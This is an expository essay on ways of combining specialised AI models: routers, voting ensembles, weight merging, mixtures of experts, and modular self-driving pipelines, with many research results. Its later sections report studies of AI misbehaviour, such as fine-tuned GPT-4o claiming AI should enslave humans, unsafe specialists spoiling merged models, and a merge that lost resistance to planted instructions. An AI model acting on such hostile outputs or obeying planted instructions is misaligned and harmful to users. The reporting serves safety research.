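In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second use of routing. If a message touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT could switch to a model that handled such topics more carefully, and switch back later. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system made this choice message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). At first, it sent messages showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that an improved GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, now handled these conversations equally well and would take them over because it answered sooner. Routing rules can therefore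 become outdated when developers improve one of the models.

OpenAI withdrew the main router for most people after four months. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning, so they would get the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* attribute the change to maximising choice. The summary *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) instead reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had hurt the number of daily users because people preferred quick answers to better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, also connects the change to people's preference for speed.

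Cost may have mattered too. If those percentages are shares of all answers, and we assume for illustration that a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, the average cost per answer would have risen by about half. A company might therefore care about a few per cent of requests.

Paying subscribers kept automatic switching for longer, though in March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, when the fast model passed a request to the reasoning model, users might see no sign of it if the reasoning was brief.

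In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that one model now gave both quick and carefully reasoned answers on the Plus and Pro plans, and that subscribers could set the effort with a slider. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, with no change in tone or style. On 14 September, it stopped switching automatically from quick answers to reasoning on those plans, and kept only the automatic switching used for safety.

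This history is weak evidence against routers in general. OpenAI had said at the launch that it planned to combine the models into one, and by December the reported complaint was about waiting, not about the router's choices being bad. The history does suggest that a router between two similar general models is useful only until one model can do both jobs. A video generator and a language model are much less alike, so a router between them may stay useful for longer.

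### What routing adds to a system's generality

A router can broaden a system's abilities with few extra resources, provided it learns when to use each new specialist. In GPT-5, this benefit was small because each of the main models could already write, translate and program. The router mainly saved time and computing on easy questions.

Joint tasks are harder for a router that picks one specialist. Someone might ask which of two balls is bouncier and where it would land if a ramp were missing. Text reasoning is better at the first part and simulation may be better at the second, but Wang and colleagues' router has to choose one method for the whole question. With invented accuracies, and assuming that errors on the two parts are independent:

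| Method | Which ball is bouncier? | Where would it land? | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for both | 80% | 45% | 36% |
| Simulation for both | 55% | 60% | 33% |
| The better method for each | 80% | 60% | 48% |

Even a perfect router could reach only 36% here. It would get the ability of one specialist, not the combined ability of both.

New tasks cause a different problem. Wang and colleagues' router always outputs a number between 0 and 1, which it uses to choose between two methods. It was trained on liquids and balls, but it would still choose a method for a video of melting ice, even if neither was suitable. A developer could add an output for "neither", but would then need examples of requests that no specialist can handle.

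Defenders of routing can reply that a router can divide a request among several models, or call a second model when the first needs help. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own models for listening and speaking, and since September 2026 it has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. It can therefore handle a joint task such as a difficult maths problem asked aloud. In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Pro several agents that work on different parts of a task in parallel. Users can open each finished part to see what the agent did, which should make mistakes easier to trace. OpenAI didn't state in the release note how much the change improved accuracy.

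A system that splits a question between specialised models needs more than a classifier. Suppose a user asks where a photograph was taken and what a hotel there costs in March. The system has to identify that the second part depends on the first, pass the place name to the next model and combine the results. A network that outputs one number can't do this. In practice a general model does this work, so the system's success on joint tasks depends heavily on that model.

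Dividing a task also gives the router more chances to go wrong. Take a request with three parts, each needing a different specialist, and the accuracies from the start of this section. If the whole request goes to one of the right specialists, all three parts come out right only about 9% of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30). If the system divides the request and routes each part separately, the figure is

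0.885³ ≈ 0.69

That is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the answers would still contain a mistake even if the system split every request and recombined the parts without error.

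## Ensembles that vote, and mistakes their members share

A router relies on the one model it picks, whereas an ensemble polls several, which takes more compute but gives the system a chance to correct a mistake.

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

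If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such models, the figure is 94.2%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematics competitions, traces the idea to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. Below one half the effect reverses, so three models that are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35% of the time.

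If the three 80% models always fail on the same questions, the vote stays at 80%. The vote can even drop to 70% if each pair of models is wrong together on a different tenth of the questions.

A common formula converts a number of voters N into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. A thousand attempts at that correlation would be equivalent to only about 3.3, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

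### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers relied on voting long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

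Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

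Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 127 inputs on which two or more failed. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They would have shared about two failures by chance, but they shared 325.

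Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still go wrong in the same places. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent this, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both.

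The experiment covered one small program, and its result was controversial. Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* to answer supporters of N-version programming. They had originally claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that it fails.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They got 48 acceptable programs from five such systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

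Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But 11,844 of the groups had no failures, so the others must have averaged about 416 each, which is more than the average single program. Only 429 inputs caused more than one program to fail, so these groups must have failed on nearly all of those inputs. Voting removed every error unless two members of a group had the same fault, in which case it was useless.

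### Language models pick the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, Helm, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. Models that picked a wrong option at random would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

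Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public information linking the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure is

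κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and their answers are independent, both will be right 81% of the time and both will choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is 0.087 / 0.187, or about 0.46. The full version uses the probability that a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice.

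Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, but the team did not establish a cause.

Both studies used models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions may exaggerate agreement because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But the reason members agree doesn't change the result of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

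### The limit on any vote

In that test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which makes it seem that a better way of choosing among their answers could recover almost all the correct ones. But if every model is wrong on a question, no vote or router that returns one of their answers can be right. Chen (2026) studied this limit across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. In a set of 330 mathematics problems that were not multiple choice, there were 17 (5.2%) that none of the models solved, so a vote or router could score at most 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

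The limit depends heavily on the format of the questions. Chen gave models 79 science questions both with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. When dozens of models choose from a short list, one is likely to pick the right option by luck, so the 98.4% for Colombian law probably overstates what the 15 models knew between them.

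Actual votes fell far short of the limit. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But when the members were about equally accurate, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best one.

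Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails. The invented example below shows why. Each group has four equally likely outcomes.

| | Models that are wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A only; B only; C only; all three | 75% |
| Group 2 | none; A and B; A and C; B and C | 25% |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. The formula for N_eff would therefore count each group as three independent votes. A developer therefore has to test the whole ensemble on questions with known answers.

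### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes an ensemble that did far better than any of its members on the second version of the puzzles Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and has two guesses at applying it to a new grid.

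The system generates up to 29 candidate answers: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 Preview and one from Claude Opus 4.5. For eight candidates, the model works from the grids as text, with a number for each colour. For ten, it works from a picture, and for the other eleven, it writes a program that transforms the grid. The models generate each candidate without seeing the others. Their instructions are short because Land found that detailed advice on how to reason pushed them towards the same wrong idea.

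Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads the reasoning behind every candidate and gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. If the first judge picks grid A then B, the second A then C, and the third B then A, grid A gets five points, B three and C one, so the system submits A and B.

The system scored 72.9% on 120 puzzles that ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, keeps hidden from developers. It cost about $39 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro, the next best entry at the time, scored 54.2% at about $16 per puzzle. Land ran the system only once on each set of puzzles, but a lead of nearly 19 points is unlikely to be luck.

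On the public puzzles, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved about 120, so most of the system's success came from generating varied candidates and having two guesses. The judges solved seven more grids by choosing among the candidates, and one more with a new answer that a judge wrote. In one of the seven cases, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and a single candidate was right. The judges identified that the candidates disagreed about how a pattern behaves at the edge of the grid and used the two guesses to cover both possibilities, which a vote count can't do.

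Of the 39 grids it missed, 22 had no correct candidate and 17 had one that the judges did not choose. In one of the 17, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed as outliers the few that accounted for them.

Within days, in February 2026, reports put Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% on the same benchmark, up from 45.1% for an earlier preview. The jump shows that the next generation of a single company's system can quickly overtake an ensemble of current models, as Land expected. It doesn't show that ensembles add nothing, since a fair test would compare Deep Think with an ensemble of equally strong models. A product sold under one name may also generate several attempts internally and choose among them, so its score isn't evidence that one attempt is enough.

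### When all the voters agree

To save money, Land's system stops after eight candidates if they largely agree. It did this on 37 test grids and was right on 36. In the exception, a legend in the grid matched symbols to colours, and the solver had to read it in reverse for the test. Every candidate used the legend as before, so the system accepted the wrong answer without generating more candidates.

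Suppose that one question in ten is a trap that catches all three members of an ensemble. On the other questions, each member is wrong one time in nine, independently of the rest. Each is then right 80% of the time overall, as in the first example, but agreement has a different meaning:

| Result of the vote | Right, with independent errors | Right, with traps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 98.5% | 86.2% |
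| 2 to 1 | 80.0% | 88.9% |

With traps, a unanimous answer is slightly less reliable than a split one. Voting still corrects many of the independent errors and raises accuracy from 80% to about 87%, but adding more members can't raise it above 90%.

Real panels of models show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models checked about 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 and wrong on 51. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 for a panel of ten.

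Having a judge choose the answer doesn't solve the problem if the judge makes the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Land used the same model for his judges and most of his candidates. A mixed panel of judges did worse, apparently because GPT-5.2 was the best judge.

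An engineer can find many of the members' independent mistakes without knowing the right answers, because those mistakes show up as disagreements. A mistake that the members share produces no disagreement, so the engineer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to find it, such as a measurement or an answer worked out by hand.

### Voting by specialists

The language models in these studies are generalists, so every voter has some chance of being right on every question. In an ensemble of specialists, most voters may be outside their field. Take the figures from the router example, where the right specialist answers correctly 95% of the time and the others 30%. If three specialists vote and the system needs two correct votes, it is right with probability

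0.95 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.05 × 0.3² ≈ 0.49

The physics specialist alone would be right 95% of the time on a physics question, but the vote cuts that to 49%. The loss is smaller if the other two models give different wrong answers and the system can break a three-way tie in the specialist's favour. But language models often choose the same wrong option, so a developer can't rely on the other two to differ.

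The obvious remedy is to give more weight to the model that is good at the subject. The system then has to identify each question's subject and the right model for it, which is what a router does. Voting makes more sense among specialists in the same field, such as five physics predictors that all forecast whether a tower will fall. The specialists should also have different origins. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes an ensemble of 17 vision-language models, five of them from one family, in which related models sometimes made the same error and outvoted the best member.

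Land's candidates are an intermediate case, because the same general models approach each puzzle in different ways. Of the 130 test grids that received all 29 candidates, text candidates alone solved two, picture candidates alone solved six, and programs alone solved seven. Presenting a problem in different ways can therefore produce some of the variety that specialists would provide, without most of the voters working outside their field.

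An ordinary vote adds little on joint tasks, because it returns one member's answer and can't combine parts of different answers. Land's judges are allowed to write a new answer. They did so 17 times, which solved one extra grid that all 29 candidates had got wrong. Some candidates had correctly divided the grid into rooms, others had read the arrows that showed which room to recolour, and a judge combined the two. This required a general model that could follow all the candidates' reasoning.

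## Specialists merged into one network

A merged network takes about as much computation to run as one specialist, whereas an ensemble has to run all its members on every question. But after merging, engineers can no longer inspect or remove a single specialist.

### Adding changes to a base model

A specialist made from a general model is that model plus a change to its weights. In *task arithmetic*, developers add and subtract these changes. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the base model's weights from each specialist's, multiplied the differences by a scale λ, and added them to the base:

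merged = base + λ × (change A + change B + …)

The specialists must all come from the same base model. Two invented weights are enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Specialist A | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Specialist B | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Change A | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Change B | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Merged, λ = 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Merged, λ = 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.35 |

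With λ = 1, the merged network includes both specialists' changes in full. The changes to weight 1 partly cancel, while weight 2 moves further than it did in either specialist. With λ = 0.5, the merged network is the plain average of the two specialists, which avoids overshooting but includes only half of each change.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on eight versions of CLIP, an image model, each tuned for one task such as recognising traffic signs. Merging two of them kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. These figures overstate how much of the gain from tuning survives merging, because the untuned model could already do part of each task. In the largest CLIP model they used, tuning raised average accuracy from 64.8% to 94.0%. A merged model that kept 91.2% of the tuned accuracy would score about 86%, keeping roughly 72% of the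 improvement.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) attributes the method's success to *weight disentanglement*, which means that each task's change affects the network's output only on that task's inputs. Given a traffic sign, the merged network behaves as if it contained only the traffic-sign change. If this held exactly, a specialist's faults would also appear only on that specialist's inputs. But the definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, so it guarantees nothing about joint tasks.

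Task arithmetic can help a little with new tasks. Ilharco and colleagues used it to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp examples. They took the change in a model's weights from training on labelled Amazon reviews, added the change from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the change from training on unlabelled Amazon text. Across two such targets and three model sizes, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher than when using the other site's classifier directly. The new task was very close to the old one, and that classifier was already right at least 87% of the time.

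### What survived in a merge of four specialists

Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tested merging on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that chooses one of several described options and never writes text. From one released version they trained a plain model and four specialists. Each specialist saw extra examples of one kind: options with misleading names, a set of 12 categories for staff requests, texts with planted instructions to choose a wrong answer, or texts padded with filler. For each skill they calculated

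gain kept = (merged − plain) / (specialist − plain)

If the plain model scores 60%, the specialist 80% and the merged model 70%, the merged model has kept half of the specialist's gain. General accuracy is the percentage of 743 ordinary questions answered correctly, which was 92.6% for the plain model.

| Method | Average gain kept | General accuracy, compared with plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four (λ = 0.25) | 52% | +1.7 points |
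| All four changes in full (λ = 1) | 42% | −9.0 points |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 points |
| One model trained on all the data | 116% and 120% | +0.9 and +0.3 points |

TIES is a published method for reducing conflicts between specialists' weight changes. It keeps only the largest changes from each specialist, determines whether they sum to an increase or a decrease for each weight, and averages the changes in that direction. For weight 1 in the earlier example, it would discard specialist B's −0.1 and use specialist A's +0.4.

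The loss of general accuracy from adding all the changes in full is better supported than the difference between 52% and 42%. Khan and colleagues retrained one specialist from different random starting conditions and repeated the merge. With one retrained version, the full sum kept 66% of the gains instead of 42%, while the average kept 46%. General accuracy fell by at least 6 points in every version of the full sum.

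Training one model on all the data was clearly better than any merge. That model kept more than 100% of the gains because it learned from all four specialists' extra examples. Training a version of Laya also takes only about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. Merging makes more sense when training takes a lot of compute or the developer has the specialists but not their data.

Looking for the weights that changed most would not have revealed where the skills were. Laya's final layers contain only about 6% of its weights but account for about half of the total squared change. When Khan and colleagues copied only those layers from a specialist into the plain model, it gained none of the specialist's skill. Most of the change was random variation between training runs.

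The study used one small model, synthetic texts, and labels written by a language model, and Khan and colleagues do not claim that the percentages apply to larger models. Before running the new experiments, they turned published explanations of merging into ten numerical predictions. Seven failed, so developers can't yet reliably predict what a merge will keep.

### Turning specialists into a mixture of experts

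A mixture of experts avoids averaging some of the weights. Each layer of a language model usually contains an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The experts that the gate chooses between are feed-forward parts.

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) built such a network from specialists in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights, and trained one copy each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of questions each copy then answered correctly.

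| Model | School mathematics | Code | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 14.7 | 12.8 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics specialist | 39.5 | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| Code specialist | 12.0 | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia specialist | 11.7 | 11.0 | 57.2 |

The team then placed the three specialists' feed-forward parts side by side in one network, with the original Llama 2's as a fourth expert, and averaged all the other weights. The gate scores the experts for each token x and runs the best two:

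output = g₁ × F₁(x) + g₂ × F₂(x)

F₁ and F₂ are the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are their shares, which add up to 1. If the mathematics expert outputs 2 with a share of 0.7 and the code expert outputs 4 with a share of 0.3, the result is 2.6. The gate was new and the parts had never worked together, so the team trained the whole network on another 80 billion tokens from all the subjects.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that the combined network came closer to the specialists in mathematics and code while keeping abilities the specialists had lost. It also did better on every task than an earlier method that keeps the specialists separate and routes each request among them. The network can use the mathematics expert for one word and the code expert for the next, so it is well suited to tasks that combine subjects. But the benchmarks mostly tested one subject at a time, so they don't show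 how well it does on such tasks.

### Do the experts have recognisable specialities?

Most mixtures of experts train all their experts together, without assigning them subjects. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts five such models used on nine sets of questions, including sets on medicine, law and programming. Their isolation score is 1 minus the average similarity between one subject's pattern of expert use and the others'. In a layer with two experts, if 80% of medical tokens go to the first and 20% to the second, and legal tokens split the opposite way, the score is 0.53. With a 70–30 split, it is 0.28.

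On medical questions, Qwen3-235B scored 0.58, GLM-4.6 scored 0.39 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. The experts in the Qwen models were therefore more specialised than those in the other models, but they were still far from exclusive to any one subject.

*RouterInterp* (2026) reports weaker divisions. It compares how much text from each source in the Pile, a large collection of training text, reaches each expert. Most experts received about the usual share or less. If they specialised by source, a few would receive many times the usual share and the rest almost nothing. The paper considers the possibility that each expert instead handles a scattered collection of very small topics.

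*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that any specialisation comes from how the whole network represents text. The gate applies a linear calculation to each token's internal vector, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. Researchers don't yet understand well how networks arrange those vectors. Different neurons within the same expert also matter for different subjects, according to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026).

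An engineer who finds a medical error therefore can't expect to fix it by replacing "the medical expert". This is more likely to work in Branch-Train-MiX, because its experts start with known subjects. But removing the code expert would still leave the code specialist's contribution in the averaged attention weights, and the later training changed all the parts together.

### Multiplying the models' probabilities

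Developers can also leave the weights alone and combine the models' outputs at each token. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, multiply the specialists' probabilities for each possible next token and divide by the base model's:

combined ∝ mathematics × coding / base

The method then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The base and coding models give each token 50%, while the mathematics model gives the first 90%. The coding and base probabilities cancel, so the combination also gives the first token 90%. Kumar and colleagues prove that the method works exactly if at most one specialist differs from the base model at each step. In principle, the combined system could then solve a trigonometry problem that needs an identity from one specialist in one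 line and an identity from another in the next.

They tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 2B and two specialists made from it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Base | Coding specialist | Mathematics specialist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
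| MBPP+ (code) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combination lost some mathematical ability but beat the coding specialist at code, by six points on HumanEval+ (ten of 164 problems). It runs all three models for every token.

Kumar and colleagues report that performance fell very sharply as they added more specialists, but they give no figures. The combined model often wrote what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. The researchers think this probably happened because the specialists differed in when they would stop writing.

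The rule multiplies the probabilities from k specialists and divides by the base model's probability k − 1 times, which can turn small differences into large ones. If the base model gives a 50% chance of stopping at the end of a program and every specialist gives 40%, two specialists together give 31% and four give 16%. This makes the method hard to extend to dozens of specialists, at least without a separate way to decide when an answer is finished. The experiment used only one base model and did not include a strong comparison with weight merging.

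### Training one model on many experts' text

The best evidence that combined specialists can pass the joint-task test comes from an experiment that merged their writing. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large network of facts and divided it into 5,000 clusters. Each simulated expert knew one cluster and wrote short paragraphs about it. One expert might write "The teacher of Arlen is Brisa" and another "The birthplace of Brisa is Corvale", but neither could say where Arlen's teacher was born.

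The team trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on 6 million such paragraphs. They also included up to 80,000 two-step facts, each entirely within one expert's knowledge, to show the model what two-step questions look like. The test used only two-step questions that crossed from one expert's knowledge to another's.

The model answered 34% of them correctly, while guessing from which words usually appear together scored about 20%. Phrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, such as Brisa's name, it scored more than 60%.

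The improvement depended on diverse data. Accuracy rose steadily as the team added more examples of two-step facts, so the model needed many examples of combined facts as well as the facts themselves. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its failures came from combining them. A network can therefore contain all the facts that a joint task needs and still fail at the task.

Abreu and colleagues trained a single model instead of joining existing ones, so their result doesn't show that merging weights would have the same effect. Like the Laya study, it indicates that a developer who has the specialists' data can do more with it than with their finished weights. It also suggests that a large language model is already a combination of specialists, since it learns from text by lawyers, programmers and many others.

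### Narrow training with broad effects

In Branch-Train-MiX, training on code roughly halved the code specialist's trivia score. Narrow training can also change how a model treats people. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers on those questions.

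Two controls help to narrow down the cause. Tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so it wasn't a general result of training on code. Tuning on code with the same flaws also did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which meant the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that tuning on insecure code erodes the internal structures that keep the model's behaviour safe, so the damage appears on other subjects too. OpenAI researchers proposed a different explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters became stronger after such tuning. On this account, the model learns to produce the kind of text such a character would write, whatever the subject. The security-class control fits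 this explanation better, since the same flawed code might be expected to cause similar erosion. Both explanations could be partly right.

A specialist made from a general model is tuned on narrow data for a narrow use, but it keeps the general model's broad knowledge. The GPT-4o tuned on insecure code still had everything it had learned about people, politics and medicine, and the tuning affected how it used that knowledge. A chess program built from scratch has no such knowledge to affect. If a router sent the tuned model only programming requests, users would still get insecure code but would rarely see its other answers. In a merged network, its weights would affect the answer to every request.

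### Merging with an unsafe specialist

Hammoud and colleagues (2024) tested whether merging spreads unsafe behaviour. *AlignMerge* (2025) summarises their finding as "one bad model spoils the bunch", meaning that one unsafe specialist can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour, making it easier to manipulate and more likely to produce toxic text, while its scores on ordinary tasks hardly change. *AlignMerge* also states that merged models can be highly unsafe even when every specialist was safe, and a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns of the same possibility. This would be harder to prevent, because testing the specialists first would not reveal it.

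Averaging an unsafe specialist with safe ones may not reduce its unsafe behaviour much. In the Laya study, averaging reduced each specialist's change to a quarter of its size, but about half of its skill remained. If unsafe behaviour persists to the same degree, one unsafe specialist among four would still have a large effect.

Safety training is itself a change to a base model, so merging can dilute it too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 with their own base models. As the share of the base model grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that this creates no new danger, because anyone can already download the base models. That is a fair point about deliberate misuse, but the merged model would still be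 less safe for ordinary users than the tuned one.

The Laya results may include an example of a lost safeguard. One specialist had learned to ignore planted instructions, but the merge that applied all four changes in full was slightly worse at ignoring them than the plain model. The difference was two of 106 test items, which could be chance, but the merge kept none of the specialist's advantage, which was itself only nine items.

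*AlignMerge* describes one way to reduce these risks, SafeMERGE, which compares a specialist's layers with those of a safety-trained model and restores the ones that have moved too far. SafeMERGE reduced harmful outputs from Llama 2 and Qwen models with little loss of ability, but it doesn't guarantee that the next merge will be safe. Testing every merge is impractical, since ten specialists can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before a developer varies λ.

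Subtraction is another option if the developer still has the unsafe specialist's weights. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model reduced the share to 0.8% and only slightly worsened its predictions of ordinary text. According to the survey, stronger subtraction often makes a model less fluent and less capable. The developer also has to know which specialist to subtract, and a standard test might not identify it, since the toxic version of GPT-2 predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as the original.

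## Self-driving cars built from separate modules

Merging specialist models makes it hard to tell which one caused a mistake. The classic design for a self-driving car keeps its modules separate and can record what each one outputs, so investigators can retrace what led to a crash. Driving is also a single task, which might make a car's errors easier to predict than a general model's. But almost anything can turn up on a road, so even a system that only drives faces an open-ended range of situations.

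The design is a pipeline with five main stages. *Perception* turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of labelled objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians. *Tracking* matches each new list to earlier ones to work out each object's speed and direction. *Prediction* estimates where each object will go next. *Planning* chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted positions, and *control* converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

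Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. Perception lists a bicycle and a van, tracking finds that only the bicycle is moving, prediction forecasts that it will swing out around the van, and the planner slows the car. In the simplest version, the planner receives the list of objects but no images. If perception labels the cyclist as a signpost, the planner has no information that would make it slow the car.

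### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars did a much narrower task than driving in general. They drove themselves only on routes the company had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, and never in heavy rain or snow. By March 2018, the fleet had driven one 11-mile loop in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. On the evening of 18 March, a car on that loop killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

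The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
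| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the same two paths |
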